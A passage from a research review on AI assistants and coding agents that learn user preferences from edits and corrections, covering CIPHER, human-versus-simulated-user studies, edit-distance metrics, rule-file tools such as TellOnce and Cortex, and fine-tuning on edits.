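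The paper reports that CIPHER won 23.7% of its comparisons with the oracle, which is impossible with 15 pairs. Three wins would be 20% and four would be 26.7%, so 23.7% may be a misprint of 26.7%. The figure doesn't match a share of the evaluators' 105 individual votes either, since 25 votes would be 23.8%. In any case, CIPHER lost most of these comparisons.

In the second check, three people edited 20 summaries without knowing which came from CIPHER and which from the oracle. On average, each person's edits totaled 211 tokens of edit distance for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for the oracle's, or about 21 and 10 tokens per summary if each system wrote half. The three people left 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 76.7% of the oracle's unchanged.

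The simulated user, GPT-4, had changed far more, at 165 tokens per summary for CIPHER and 33 for the oracle. CIPHER's figure includes its early, poor drafts, but the oracle doesn't learn, so its drafts should be about equally good throughout. People changed the oracle's drafts roughly a third as much as GPT-4 did.

Both checks assigned people a preference instead of using their own. The evaluators had to assume that they preferred a given style, for example because they wanted to get the main opinions from a film review quickly. The editors were told to leave a text alone if it already fit the preference they were given. These checks therefore test whether people agree with GPT-4 about which texts fit a description. CIPHER had learned its rules only from GPT-4's edits. The editing check also left out the system that learns nothing, so it can't show that CIPHER saved anyone work. Gao and colleagues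 named a test with people in the loop as future work, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, which builds on their tasks, still listed a human study as future work in 2026.

### The same experiment with GPT-4o and with people

Felix Gröner and Erin Chiou of Arizona State University ran a simplified version of the experiment twice, first with a model as the user and then with people, and reported both in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. Each user revised summaries of Wikipedia articles for one target audience, such as busy managers or young children watching television.

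The study compared three systems, all based on GPT-4o. One was not designed to learn from the user's edits. The in-context system put the user's last five drafts and their edited versions into the prompt. The rule system kept a single list of preferences. After each edit, GPT-4o inferred preferences from the draft and the edited version, then merged them into the list. Neither learning system used retrieval.

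In the simulation, GPT-4o revised 20 summaries per run for one of four audiences, with twelve runs per system. As in Gao and colleagues' setup, it first decided whether a draft needed editing. Gröner and Chiou scored each draft by its similarity to the edited version, using BERTScore. Both learning systems beat the one without learning after a single example, but neither improved measurably between the second summary and the last. For managers, the system without learning did about as well as the others, presumably because GPT-4o's default summaries are already close to the ones it produces when editing for managers.

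For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 76 adults in the United States, 60 through the paid-study platform Prolific and 16 from a pool of undergraduates. Each participant was given one audience, either children or managers, and saw ten articles with draft summaries. Participants rated how appropriate each draft was for that audience on a scale from 0 to 100, then revised it in a text box that already contained the draft. Sixty-four people finished. The researchers excluded 18 who took less than five minutes, which is too short to read everything, and another 16 who left the first summary unchanged. Of the remaining 30, 9 used the system without learning, 13 used the in-context system and 8 used the rule system.

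Among these people, the in-context system's drafts were no closer to the edited versions at the end than at the beginning (p = .31), and neither were the drafts written without learning (p = .29). Only the rule system improved (p = .003). Gröner and Chiou don't trust this gain, because all eight people in that group seemed to have just cut sentences, with little or no rephrasing. The rule system also needed an extra model call after each edit, so its pages loaded more slowly, which may have tired people or driven away the more careful ones. The exclusions also removed the most people from this group, especially those writing for children. Gröner and Chiou conclude that learning preferences brought people no benefit, which contradicts the simulation.

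### How much the experiment can show

The data don't support a conclusion this strong. With groups of 8 to 13 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. It also compared the first and last summaries within each group, and a significant change in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ.

The exclusions also make improvement easier to find, because everyone who remained had edited the first draft but was free to accept the last one. The excluded people may also have behaved like many users of a real assistant. Gröner and Chiou repeated the analysis with the 16 people who had left the first summary unchanged, and again only the rule system improved. However, the printed result, t(14) = 2.24 with p = .002, is inconsistent, because that t value corresponds to a one-sided p of about .02.

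Writing for an assigned audience is also a poor substitute for following one's own preferences. The participants had to imagine what children or managers would like, and probably had no settled habits in writing for either. Two people writing for children may have had different ideas of a good summary, and each may have changed their mind while working.

Gröner and Chiou acknowledge that their systems were simpler than those in the original research and should do worse. Leaving out retrieval probably mattered little, because each person wrote for the same audience each time, so there was only one context to recognize. The simplifications cannot explain why the two experiments disagree, since the same systems worked when GPT-4o simulated the user. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of articles and the wording of the audience descriptions. Still, this is the most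 direct evidence that a method can work with a simulated user but not reliably with people.

### Cutting sentences and stopping early

The edited summaries for children suggest part of the reason. The figures below compare the summaries GPT-4o revised in the simulation with those people revised.

| Summaries revised for children | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Number of summaries | 180 | 130 |
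| Average length in tokens | 157.3 | 87.6 |
| Lexical diversity (distinct words as a share of all words) | .66 | .75 |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 76.8 | 63.6 |

GPT-4o's versions were almost twice as long, which may partly explain the difference in lexical diversity, because longer texts repeat more words. The readability scores fit what the researchers saw in the edits. Deleting sentences from an adult's summary shortens it but leaves the difficult wording in the remaining sentences. For managers, the differences were much smaller, and only the difference in length was significant.

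Gröner and Chiou describe GPT-4o's style as more extreme and more consistent than people's. When a simulated user rewrites every summary as an excited story, the system can learn the style from one example. People's edits were smaller and varied more. Gröner and Chiou attribute this to satisficing, meaning that people make the smallest change that produces an acceptable text. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling participants not to take too long over each summary.

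In one published example, a participant writing for children received a draft about NotebookLM, Google's note-taking tool, and cut it to two sentences. The result still called the tool "AI-driven" and mentioned PDFs. From this edit, the model inferred eleven preferences, including a factual tone, no imagery and no figurative language. These are odd rules for a children's program meant to be exciting and fun. The participant had probably just deleted some text, but the prompt told the model to infer preferences from the changes the user had made "(or not made)" and listed features to consider, including imagery. The draft already lacked imagery, and the model recorded that absence as something the user wanted.

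Other edits showed the user's preferences more clearly, but the system still missed them. In the last round of the in-context condition, the model's draft for children described a messaging app "amassing 70,000 reserved usernames". The participant rewrote the whole text in a chatty voice, calling the app silly and fun and asking the audience "And do you know what?" GPT-4o hadn't written like this despite several earlier examples in its prompt. The rule system had trouble with simpler preferences too. It correctly noted that one user had shortened a summary significantly, but it didn't record the length before or after, and later drafts got no shorter.

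### What people leave unchanged

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had argued that a ready draft influences what the user writes. This effect, called anchoring, is hard to see in an edited text because we don't know what the person would have written without the draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 participants did writing tasks in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They did some tasks alone, and for others they supplied details and edited the draft a model wrote from those details.

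Editing moved the drafts closer to the participant's own unaided writing, as measured by a model trained to recognize authors by their style. The edited drafts were also closer to that writing than to other people's. The edits therefore contain information about the individual that a system could learn from. One person changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and others adopted British spelling, added religious language, removed flowery phrases or added clichés.

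Even so, the edited texts remained closer in style to the model's writing than to the participants' own. The participants rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as what they had written alone, so they either didn't notice the difference or didn't mind it. A system that learns only from the edits would therefore miss many of the person's habits. That may not be a mistake, since people may not care about everything that a style measure picks up. The participants also wrote the unaided texts for different tasks, which may have exaggerated the gap.

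*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that people often don't edit at all. In the main study, 1,501 British adults first wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a political proposal, then were asked to edit a model's version until it reflected that opinion. They edited only 23% of these paragraphs, and mostly very little. On a scale where 1 means that two texts are identical, the median edited paragraph scored 0.96.

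These writers preferred the model's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and about half of those times they said it reflected their opinion better. But readers judged writers to be more politically extreme when a model had helped with the paragraph, which most writers had said they didn't want. In a follow-up study, Röttger and colleagues warned some writers about such effects, but those writers didn't edit any more often.

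This is a problem for CIPHER, which treats an edit below a threshold size as approval of the rules behind the draft. With writers like these, it would count its rules as approved after at least three quarters of the drafts, including those with features the writer objects to. The problem doesn't appear with the two-step simulated user, which leaves a draft alone only after GPT-4 has judged that the draft fits the preference.

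Some people skip corrections even when the stakes are higher. *Editing with AI* (2025) studied doctors in India who corrected a model's answers to patients' questions. A few doctors admitted to skipping minor corrections when an answer seemed "good enough". The corrections they did make included converting prices from dollars to rupees and using the local name for a type of eye surgery. Either could become a useful rule, but only if the doctor makes the correction.

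### Edits that aren't preferences

Every edit in Gao and colleagues' simulation comes from a stylistic preference, but real users also edit for other reasons. Baumler and colleagues' participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, even though the model had written those drafts from the participants' own notes.

The largest collection of real edits comes from a commercial product that listens to medical visits and drafts the clinician's notes. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analyzed 30,000 visits in more than 50 specialties. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one "ungrounded" edit, meaning that the clinician added something the model's input didn't support. The clinician may have seen a test result, or remembered a conversation that the product hadn't recorded.

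Jeong and colleagues are concerned with fine-tuning, where edits that add information the model lacks can train it to make things up. Written rules have a similar weakness. If a clinician adds a potassium level to a note, a system that explains every edit as a preference might write the rule "include recent lab results", and the next draft would then need a result the model has never seen. Jeong and colleagues separate such additions from "personal" edits, such as using bullet points or abbreviating medical terms, which are the ones a rule learner should look for. Their categories overlap, because a clinician who shortens a passage may be expressing a habit or removing something irrelevant to that patient. The notes belong to a company that employs or employed most of the researchers, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

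### What edit distance measures

Researchers assume that edit distance reflects the user's effort, and that a low distance shows the system has understood her. The first assumption holds up fairly well. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, had four accounting experts correct the same 200 model-written answers and timed each correction. Levenshtein distance had a correlation of 0.68 with editing time, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation.

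The correlation for Levenshtein distance fell to 0.59 when the calculation treated the reference text the experts worked from as available for copying. An alternative measure, which counts how many new pieces are needed to assemble the edited text from the available material, reached 0.81. Moving or pasting a paragraph adds little to this count but a lot to the Levenshtein distance. Among professional translators using software that didn't support moving blocks of text, the two measures did about equally well.

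*MindCopilot* (2026) uses case studies to illustrate the opposite problem, that Levenshtein distance undercounts short corrections that take thought, such as a changed name or causal claim. The paper proposes a replacement that gives more weight to changes in facts and reasoning. This requires judging why the user made the change, which is also difficult when learning rules from edits.

The second assumption is much weaker. In Gröner and Chiou's study, participants' appropriateness ratings for the drafts had a correlation of only 0.37 with the similarity between draft and edited version, and −0.32 with Levenshtein distance. So the amount of editing accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. The ratings may be noisy too, but they suggest that people often leave text they don't much like. A method that minimizes edit distance could therefore score well by producing drafts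 that people only tolerate.

### Simulated users in other tasks

Researchers have found similar gaps between people and simulated users in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as customer service requests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same benchmark. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback, while people's judgments varied more.

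In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on easier ones. On tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded with 30.8% of people in the United States. On tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, they succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Researchers therefore may not be able to correct simulated results by discounting them all.

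Learning one person's preferences probably requires a more accurate simulation than these tasks do, since simulating an average user isn't enough. Gröner and Chiou mention an earlier finding that GPT-4 couldn't reproduce a particular person's answers to psychological questionnaires, even with an extensive biography. The simulators in all these studies may be weaker than current models, but a better model won't necessarily be better at imitating a lazy editor. Simulation is still useful for discarding methods that fail even under easy conditions, which is roughly how Gröner and Chiou used it to choose what to test on people.

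### Learning from people's own edits

*DoubleAgents*, the system for planning outreach and writing emails, comes closer to the intended use. Its users edit emails and plans according to their own preferences, and the system turns those edits into written policies and templates for later use. Ten people from a university community tried it on two consecutive days, each time scheduling four speakers, simulated by models, for four seminar dates.

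Participants' ratings of the effort the system required fell from 3.20 to 1.88 out of 7 between the two sessions (p = .054), and their ratings of how well the policies and templates matched their values rose from 5.50 to 6.12. One participant said that the system had learned their style, "so I edited fewer times this time." However, the researchers don't report the number of edits, and nobody used a version that didn't learn, so the drop in effort could come from practice at scheduling the same kind of seminar two days in a row.

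The researchers also tested how well the system judged the scope of policies, meaning which ones applied, using 30 situations from these sessions and the policies that participants had approved. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and unnecessary policies, the system scored 0.70 when it worked from a summary of the current situation, but no higher than 0.27 when it worked from the raw details of speakers and dates. How the system described the context made more difference than how much detail it had.

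Two doctoral students then used the system to organize three real events, inviting 27 speakers over periods of 4 to 12 days. Before each event, they spent at least two hours practicing with simulated invitees based on the real candidates, and during the event they approved every action. Both found that the drafts and policies improved as they revised them. The rules from practice still applied in predictable situations, but real invitees raised questions that the simulated ones hadn't, so the students had to keep adjusting the rules. One went back to the simulation for more practice, explaining that "real life is super complex."

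## Rules learned from corrections to coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads and changes files and runs commands inside a project. Programmers have good reason to correct it carefully, because they have to maintain the code it writes. An agent often works on the same project for weeks, so the same mistake can recur. Its rules usually live in a text file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads when it starts work and any developer can open. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% reported changing their rules to correct an agent's errors, usually by adding a prohibition.

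Coding also makes it easier to check whether the agent followed a rule. A linter, which scans code for forbidden patterns, can detect a banned function, but no program can reliably measure whether a summary is "whimsical". However, many coding rules describe what is correct or what a team has agreed on, which is usually easier to state than one person's taste. Experiments with these rules are therefore better tests of whether agents follow written rules than of whether a system understands a user's preferences.

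### From a correction to an intervention

TellOnce, which Zhou and colleagues first released in June 2026, turns a correction into a rule and, where possible, a check. In one of their worked examples, the user tells the agent, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." A comment is a note in the code that the computer ignores. The correction then goes through these steps:

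1. **Detection.** A model reads the message by itself and judges whether it might contain a lasting correction. When in doubt, it answers yes.
2. **Interpretation.** A model reads the recent conversation and works out what the user rejects and what she would still accept. It has to support this with exact quotations from her message.
3. **Storage.** The system compares the result with its existing rules and saves a new one. The rule applies to this project only and allows the agent to reword a comment if the reason survives.
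4. **Check.** A model writes a specification of when the rule applies, what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation. It also writes three to nine test cases. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers, and TellOnce activates the check only if the labels agree and the check gets every case right.
5. **Intervention.** In a later task, the agent opens a file with a comment explaining that the program retries once because an old proxy server closes idle connections. The agent keeps the retry but deletes the explanation. The check compares the two versions, reports the missing reason and requests a revision.

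The last step repairs the file after the agent has changed it. TellOnce can also block some actions in advance, but it couldn't have judged this edit before seeing the result. If the agent had shortened the comment but kept the reason, the file would have passed. Without a copy of the old comment, the judgment would have been "unknown", which doesn't trigger a revision. The agent gets at most three revision requests per user message and can appeal a judgment.

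Ordinary programs do little of this checking. In TellOnce, they check only required fields in a structured reply, word limits, and fields that must have a particular value. For other rules, a language model acts as the judge, or the rule remains as advice. In a test with 31 clearly specified rules, TellOnce correctly made no check for the 19 that couldn't be judged from the available evidence. It produced a fully validated check for 8 of the other 12. The researchers chose the 31 rules, so these results don't show how many real preferences a system could check. Where checks are possible, they seem to help. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites ContextCov, which raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3% by turning written instructions into executable checks.

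### The same corrections in five forms

To find out how much the form of a rule matters, Zhou and colleagues collected 32 long transcripts from about two months of one person's daily work with coding agents. They found 142 cases in which the agent had violated one of the user's corrections. They turned 19 of these into test tasks with 29 preferences to check, and removed those preferences from the task wording. The other 123 cases supplied the stored memories and rules. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

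| What the agent received about the user | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the written rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 written rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope and checking criteria, applied during the task | 70.1% |

Selecting the relevant rules made no difference, perhaps because 29 rules are few enough for a model to read at once. The 16-point gain in the last row comes from a combination of changes. For example, the plain version of one rule requires the agent to remove debug files before stopping. The fuller version adds that the rule applies whenever a task may create such files, and that the final state of the workspace is what should be checked. This extra information might help an agent even without a checker. The experiment doesn't separate the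 two effects, and all the preferences came from one person.

A larger test does separate them. Zhou and colleagues gave three simulated users fixed preferences, let each system learn from their corrections, then froze what it had learned and ran new tasks without any further corrections. On ClawArena, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions about a changing set of files, these were the shares of questions where the agent violated at least one preference:

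| System | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.8% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| PGMem, the best competing memory system | 73.6% | 81.5% | 88.1% |
| All of TellOnce's rules, as text | 54.6% | 58.7% | 86.3% |
| Relevant rules, as text | 49.8% | 55.5% | 84.7% |
| Full TellOnce, with checks and revisions | 34.7% | 39.2% | 68.8% |

For the first two models, putting the rules into the prompt as text reduced violations the most, by over 40 points, and the checks removed another 15 or 16. Haiku, the weakest at following the text, improved about as much from the checks but only 12 points from the text. On a set of travel-planning tasks, the selected rules alone cut violations to between 14% and 17%, and checking and revising removed at most another 2.7 points. Task scores hardly changed in either benchmark.

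The results for the full system are probably too favorable because GPT-6 Luna simulated the users, wrote and applied the checks, and judged whether the final answers violated a preference. The checks may therefore have matched the judge's interpretation of a rule more closely than they would match a real user's. The researchers compared their simulated users with 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. The simulation was good at predicting when a person would make a correction, but it identified the preference behind the correction only 67% of the time.

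A third benchmark, SWE-Together, tests coding itself, but its simulated user commented on problems with the task instead of personal preferences. After learning from 60 tasks, TellOnce raised the quality of the first version delivered on 49 new tasks by less than 2 points out of 100. After further conversation, the gain was 0.6 points for one model and 5.4 for the other.

### Replaying past fixes

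TellOnce checks whether an agent follows a rule, but not whether the rule improves the agent's work. In *Cortex*, Giampieri (2026) describes a tool for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tool keeps a rule only if it improves results on the developer's own past tasks.

At the end of a working session, Cortex looks for something that went from broken to working. It saves the broken code, the developer's original request, the fix, and a script that checks whether an attempt succeeded. The script has to reject the broken code and accept the fixed code. It also has to accept the fix when any tests the developer wrote along the way are removed, so that a later agent isn't penalized for not writing the same tests. Separately, Cortex logs every correction the developer made.

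When the same problem has come up at least three times in the log, or explains at least two failing tasks, Cortex writes a single new piece of text to prevent it. The agent then attempts the saved tasks with and without that text. For task $t$, let $p_b(t)$ be the share of attempts that succeed with the existing instructions and $p_c(t)$ the share that succeed with the candidate added. The change is

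$$\Delta_t = p_c(t) - p_b(t).$$

After a cheap preliminary test, Cortex makes three attempts per task on each side. It keeps the candidate if

$$3\sum_t \Delta_t \ge 2, \qquad \Delta_t \ge -0.34 \ \text{ for every task},$$

and if no task that had always succeeded now fails. The candidate must win at least two attempts overall, and no single task may lose more than one. The sum includes only tasks in which the candidate's text reached the agent, and Cortex never keeps text that the agent didn't use. Without this restriction, luck would count as evidence. Giampieri measured one unchanged set of instructions twice on the same tasks, and the success rates differed by 3.3 percentage points.

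Suppose a new rule raises the number of successes from zero to three on one task and from one to two on another, but lowers it from three to two on a third task that used to be reliable. The rule has won three attempts overall, but Cortex still repeats the third task and discards the rule if it loses an attempt there again. In one of Giampieri's runs, Cortex discarded a rule about reading the time for this reason, although the rule had won more attempts than it lost.

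### Four runs with a scripted developer

Giampieri built a small program for orders and invoices with four house rules. One is that the code must read the current time only through the project's own clock module, so that tests can set the clock. Code that breaks this rule can still work. A script played the developer and sent the same prewritten complaint each time the agent broke a rule. Cortex went through 26 sessions in each of four independent runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote both the code and the learned rules. Giampieri then tested the resulting instructions on 30 new tasks. The table covers the 29 that were valid in every run.

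| Type of task | Success without learned text | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a changelog entry for each visible change | 0% | 97% |
| Handle money in whole cents with the project's helper functions | 26% | 79% |
| Register, document and supply a sample for each new export format | 2% | 52% |
| Read the time through the project's clock | 55% | 82% |
| All four house rules | 22% | 77% |
| Plain bugs with no house rule | 100% | 99% |

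The overall gain was 55 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 34 to 74. Without the learned text, 94% of the failures on tasks with a house rule were working solutions that broke the rule, so the gain mostly reflects learned conventions. The scripted developer made 0.58 corrections per session during the learning sessions, compared with 0.88 in a run that logged corrections but never wrote rules. There was only one such run, so the reduction in corrections is much less certain than the gain on new tasks.

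The size of the gain depends on a setup that left the model plenty to learn. Before the first session, Giampieri redesigned the tasks that the model could already solve until the model broke the rules. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, already succeeded 88.9% of the time without the learned text and 94.4% with the text from one run. Giampieri also tried Cortex on structlog, a real open-source project. The agent passed the project's tests and linter on the first attempt in seven of eight sessions, so no problem recurred and Cortex learned nothing. A developer whose agent rarely needs correcting would gain little and still pay for the replays, which cost $33 to $129 per run in the artificial project.

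### Text that loads and guides the agent must open

Claude Code can deliver advice in several ways. A developer can tie a rule to certain files, and the program adds the rule's full text to the prompt whenever the agent reads one of them. Another way is a skill, a guide that the agent sees only as a short description until it decides to open the rest.

Of the 18 texts that Cortex kept over the four runs, 16 were rules. In tests of Cortex's candidate skills, the agent never opened the skills whose descriptions it saw all the time, though they appeared in 198 attempts. It opened skills 28 times in 66 attempts when their descriptions appeared only while it worked on matching files.

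Correct instructions didn't help when the agent didn't open them. Giampieri wrote one set by hand, knowing all four house rules, but with it the agent had only a 48.6% success rate on the tasks that involved those rules, compared with 87.5% with the set Cortex had learned in the same run. The handwritten advice on the changelog and the clock was in skills that were always available, but the agent never opened either. The project's contribution guide also stated every house rule, but without learned text the agent opened it in only 0.5% of attempts. When Giampieri pasted the whole guide into the file that the agent always reads, the success rate rose to 76.4%.

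This is probably because an agent opens a guide when it detects that it needs help, and the house rules cover mistakes it makes without detecting them. It can easily write code that uses the computer's clock, so nothing prompts it to look for advice about clocks. The same problem applies to personal preferences, since a model that can already write a summary has no obvious reason to look up how this user likes her summaries.

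Rules that load automatically need the right trigger, much as CIPHER depends on retrieving the right past contexts. In one run, Cortex set its money rules to load only when the agent read one of five files. The rules worked on the saved tasks, but on the new tasks the agent didn't read any of those files, so the rules never loaded and success stayed at 26.7%. In the other three runs, the money rules covered the whole billing folder and loaded in at least 28 of 30 attempts.

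The difference in delivery also weakened a test of whether Cortex rejects bad suggestions. Giampieri submitted 20 useless suggestions and 5 harmful ones, and Cortex kept none. But all the useless ones were skills that the agent never opened. Three harmful rules did load, though Cortex tried them almost entirely on tasks that were already failing, where harm can't be detected. The test therefore doesn't establish that Cortex would reject a harmful rule that the agent reads.

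### One team's numbered rules

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe how a team turned comments on its agents' code into numbered rules. Each time a developer accepted a comment about a mistake that might recur, the team added a rule to a shared file. The developers also kept a checklist that the agent went through before submitting code. Rule 17 illustrates the schema:

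| Field | Entry for rule 17 |
|---|---|
| Category | Architecture |
| Origin | A human reviewer's comment |
| Scope | New connections to internal services |
| Constraint | Add the connection to the list of permitted addresses |
| Reason | Otherwise a security check fails when the program runs |
| Checklist | Item 9 |
| Date added | February 28, 2026 |
| Source | The review comment about the missing entry |

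The scope and reason fields contain information that many rules in earlier experiments lacked. A developer who doubts the rule can go back to the comment that prompted it. The format would suit one person's preferences equally well, and the team stored 1,628 words of one developer's personal rules alongside 3,181 words of shared instructions. But Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty evaluate the team's shared rules, some of which simply describe correct programming, such as one covering a logic error that no developer would want.

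The evidence is one project's case report, covering 11 working sessions over four weeks with no comparison group. After the team wrote rules against nine types of mistake, none of them recurred in 74 "session-exposures". A rule has one exposure for each later session, so a rule added in the third session has eight, even if some of those sessions gave the agent no opportunity to repeat the mistake. Only 4 of the 11 sessions were for generating code, and others went to reviewing code or investigating failures. The absence of repeated mistakes is encouraging, but the rules were probably tested far fewer than 74 times.

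Not all the rules came from people correcting the agent. Of the 18 numbered rules, 7 came from human reviewers, 4 from automated review programs, 4 from problems the team or its agents found themselves, and 3 from failures in use.

Two rules also contradicted each other. Rule 1 required the agent to release a certain kind of resource after using it, and rule 8 forbade this for connections that a shared component manages. A developer noticed the conflict during a review, and the team narrowed rule 1. This was easy because one of the two behaviors was technically wrong. ConstitutionMaker's conflict between giving ten recommendations and giving one had no technically correct answer, because the right number depended on what the user wanted at that moment.

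### Why rule files keep growing

The team's file grew from 5 numbered rules to 18 in three weeks and stayed at 18 in the fourth. Over longer periods, files usually keep growing. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 public projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39.

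About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so when someone deleted at least three quarters of the file at once. Chakrabarti followed 52 files through such a rewrite and found that they then grew faster than before, by 4.8% per commit (a saved set of changes) instead of 2.8%.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why they added an instruction and then don't dare to delete it. If the chance of remembering the reason falls exponentially with the instruction's age $a$, then so does the chance of deletion, $h(a)$, and some instructions survive indefinitely. With $A$ additions per commit, the expected length of the file after $t$ commits is roughly

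$$|D_t| \approx A\,S_\infty\,t, \qquad S_\infty = \prod_{k}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr),$$

where $S_\infty$ is the share that nobody ever deletes. The fitted model puts this share at 74.5% and implies that the chance of recovering the reason halves about every three commits. The data record deletions and not memories, so this is an inference. Old instructions might also survive because they are good. Chakrabarti fitted a model in which weak instructions die young, and it matched the data less well. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits the idea that knowing the reason makes deletion easier.

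The proposed remedy is to write the reason next to the rule, in a comment visible to maintainers but not to the working agent. Chakrabarti tested this by having a model build up a list of instructions from feedback on hidden requirements. After 51 rounds, lists without comments were 211% longer than the reference list, and lists with comments were 1.4% longer. Both kinds of list met 44% of the requirements, so the comments kept the lists shorter without making the rules more effective. In the public projects, only 0.9% of instructions recorded a reason.

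How much a long file harms the agent is less clear. Chakrabarti cites research that found models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions grows, but Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions that found no significant effect of a file's length, order or contradictions. Length does make it harder to select the right rules. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged TellOnce's store from 47 rules to 497, the share of applicable rules that the system found fell from 93.3% to 80.0%, and more of the rules it selected were irrelevant.

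*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents follow an outdated instruction even when the code contradicts it and they recognize the conflict. Adding one sentence corrected this. The fix depends on distinguishing rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions, such as "We use print for progress messages". An agent can check a description against the code, but it can't check a personal preference this way because nothing in the code shows whether the user has changed her mind.

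### Deciding which rules to remove

Cortex tests deletions the same way as additions. It removes one text at a time, replays the saved tasks and makes the deletion permanent only if nothing gets measurably worse. It keeps any text that the agent never used during the test, because a guide for something that happens twice a year can look useless in a test.

In a test with Haiku, Cortex kept all four of the texts it had learned, as it should have. It also deleted one of two useless skills that Giampieri had planted. It kept the other because two tasks happened to go worse without it, although the agent had never opened that skill in those attempts. With Sonnet 5, Cortex found that two of the four learned texts could be removed. One was the rule about money, which the stronger model followed without being given it.

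Chakrabarti describes a weakness in removing texts one at a time. If two rules prevent the same mistake, each looks unnecessary while the other is present, but deleting both brings the mistake back. Testing every combination is impossible in practice, because a file with 39 rules has about 550 billion subsets. Cortex avoids part of the problem by deleting one text before it tests the next, so it can't remove both rules based on the same comparison.

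Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study comes closest to observing a person using her own rules in daily life. She kept job applications, language study and administrative records in text files that three AI agents edited every day, and logged the agents' failures over six weeks. Of 118 failures, 23 led to a new or changed written rule and 38 to a program or setting. For the other 57, correcting the document was enough. The same kind of failure recurred after the fix in 39 cases and did not recur for at least a week in 8. For the other 71, the record was too short or unclear to tell. Outdated documents were the most common problem, and they kept recurring in new forms because the files kept changing.

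The author then replayed five of the failures from copies of the files, with and without the fix, three times each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the tasks. In three of them the old failure didn't happen even without the fix, including one where the fix was a written rule. In the fourth, a mistake about outdated counts returned, and an automatic check stopped it every time. On older models, a check for em dashes, which the author bans in cover letters, rejected the only draft that contained one. A written rule about estimating how long tasks take didn't stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from overestimating.

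Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that lessons can remain after the failures that prompted them stop occurring, and recommends periodically retesting old rules. That is sensible, but three attempts are too few to justify deleting a rule. An agent that makes a mistake in one attempt out of five will avoid it in all three about half the time. The author was also the user, the maintainer of the rules and the judge of the results.

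The other records of daily use are no broader. Zhou and colleagues' transcripts cover one person for two months, and Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty's sessions cover one team for four weeks. None of these studies compared several developers working with and without learned rules, so the evidence that corrections become less frequent comes mainly from scripted or simulated users.

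## Fine-tuning on edits: theory and simulated tests

The systems described so far store what they learn about a user as text. The same edits can also be used to fine-tune the model, which stores the user's preferences in its weights. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues compare several ways to fine-tune on edits, first with proofs and then with simulated editors. Two of the four researchers, Misra and Gao, had also developed PRELUDE, and the paper reuses its two writing tasks.

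Unlike PRELUDE, this setup separates learning from testing. A company first logs edits while people use an ordinary model, the reference model. Record $i$ contains a context $x_i$, the model's draft $y_i$ and the user's version $y'_i$, which is the same as the draft if she didn't edit it. The company fine-tunes the model on all $n$ records. The new model then handles $T$ further requests, and only the edits in this second phase count in its evaluation. If the log comes from one person, the result is a personal model. If it comes from many people, the model learns what they have in common.

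### Three signals in one edit

In the invented example for CIPHER, the assistant wrote "The lake is deep and cold." and the user changed it to "• deep • cold". From that edit, a developer can get a text to imitate, a preference for the edited text over the original, and a measure of how much the user changed.

Imitation uses only the user's version. Supervised fine-tuning looks for the model that makes the edited texts most likely:

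$$\hat\pi_{\text{SFT}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(y'_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that model $\pi$ writes $y$ in context $x$.

Preference training uses both versions. The user could have kept the sentence and didn't, so presumably she likes the bullets better. Let $g_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measure how much more likely a text is under $\pi$ than under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Direct preference optimization looks for

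$$\hat\pi_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g_\pi(x_i,y'_i)-\beta\,g_\pi(x_i,y_i)\big),$$

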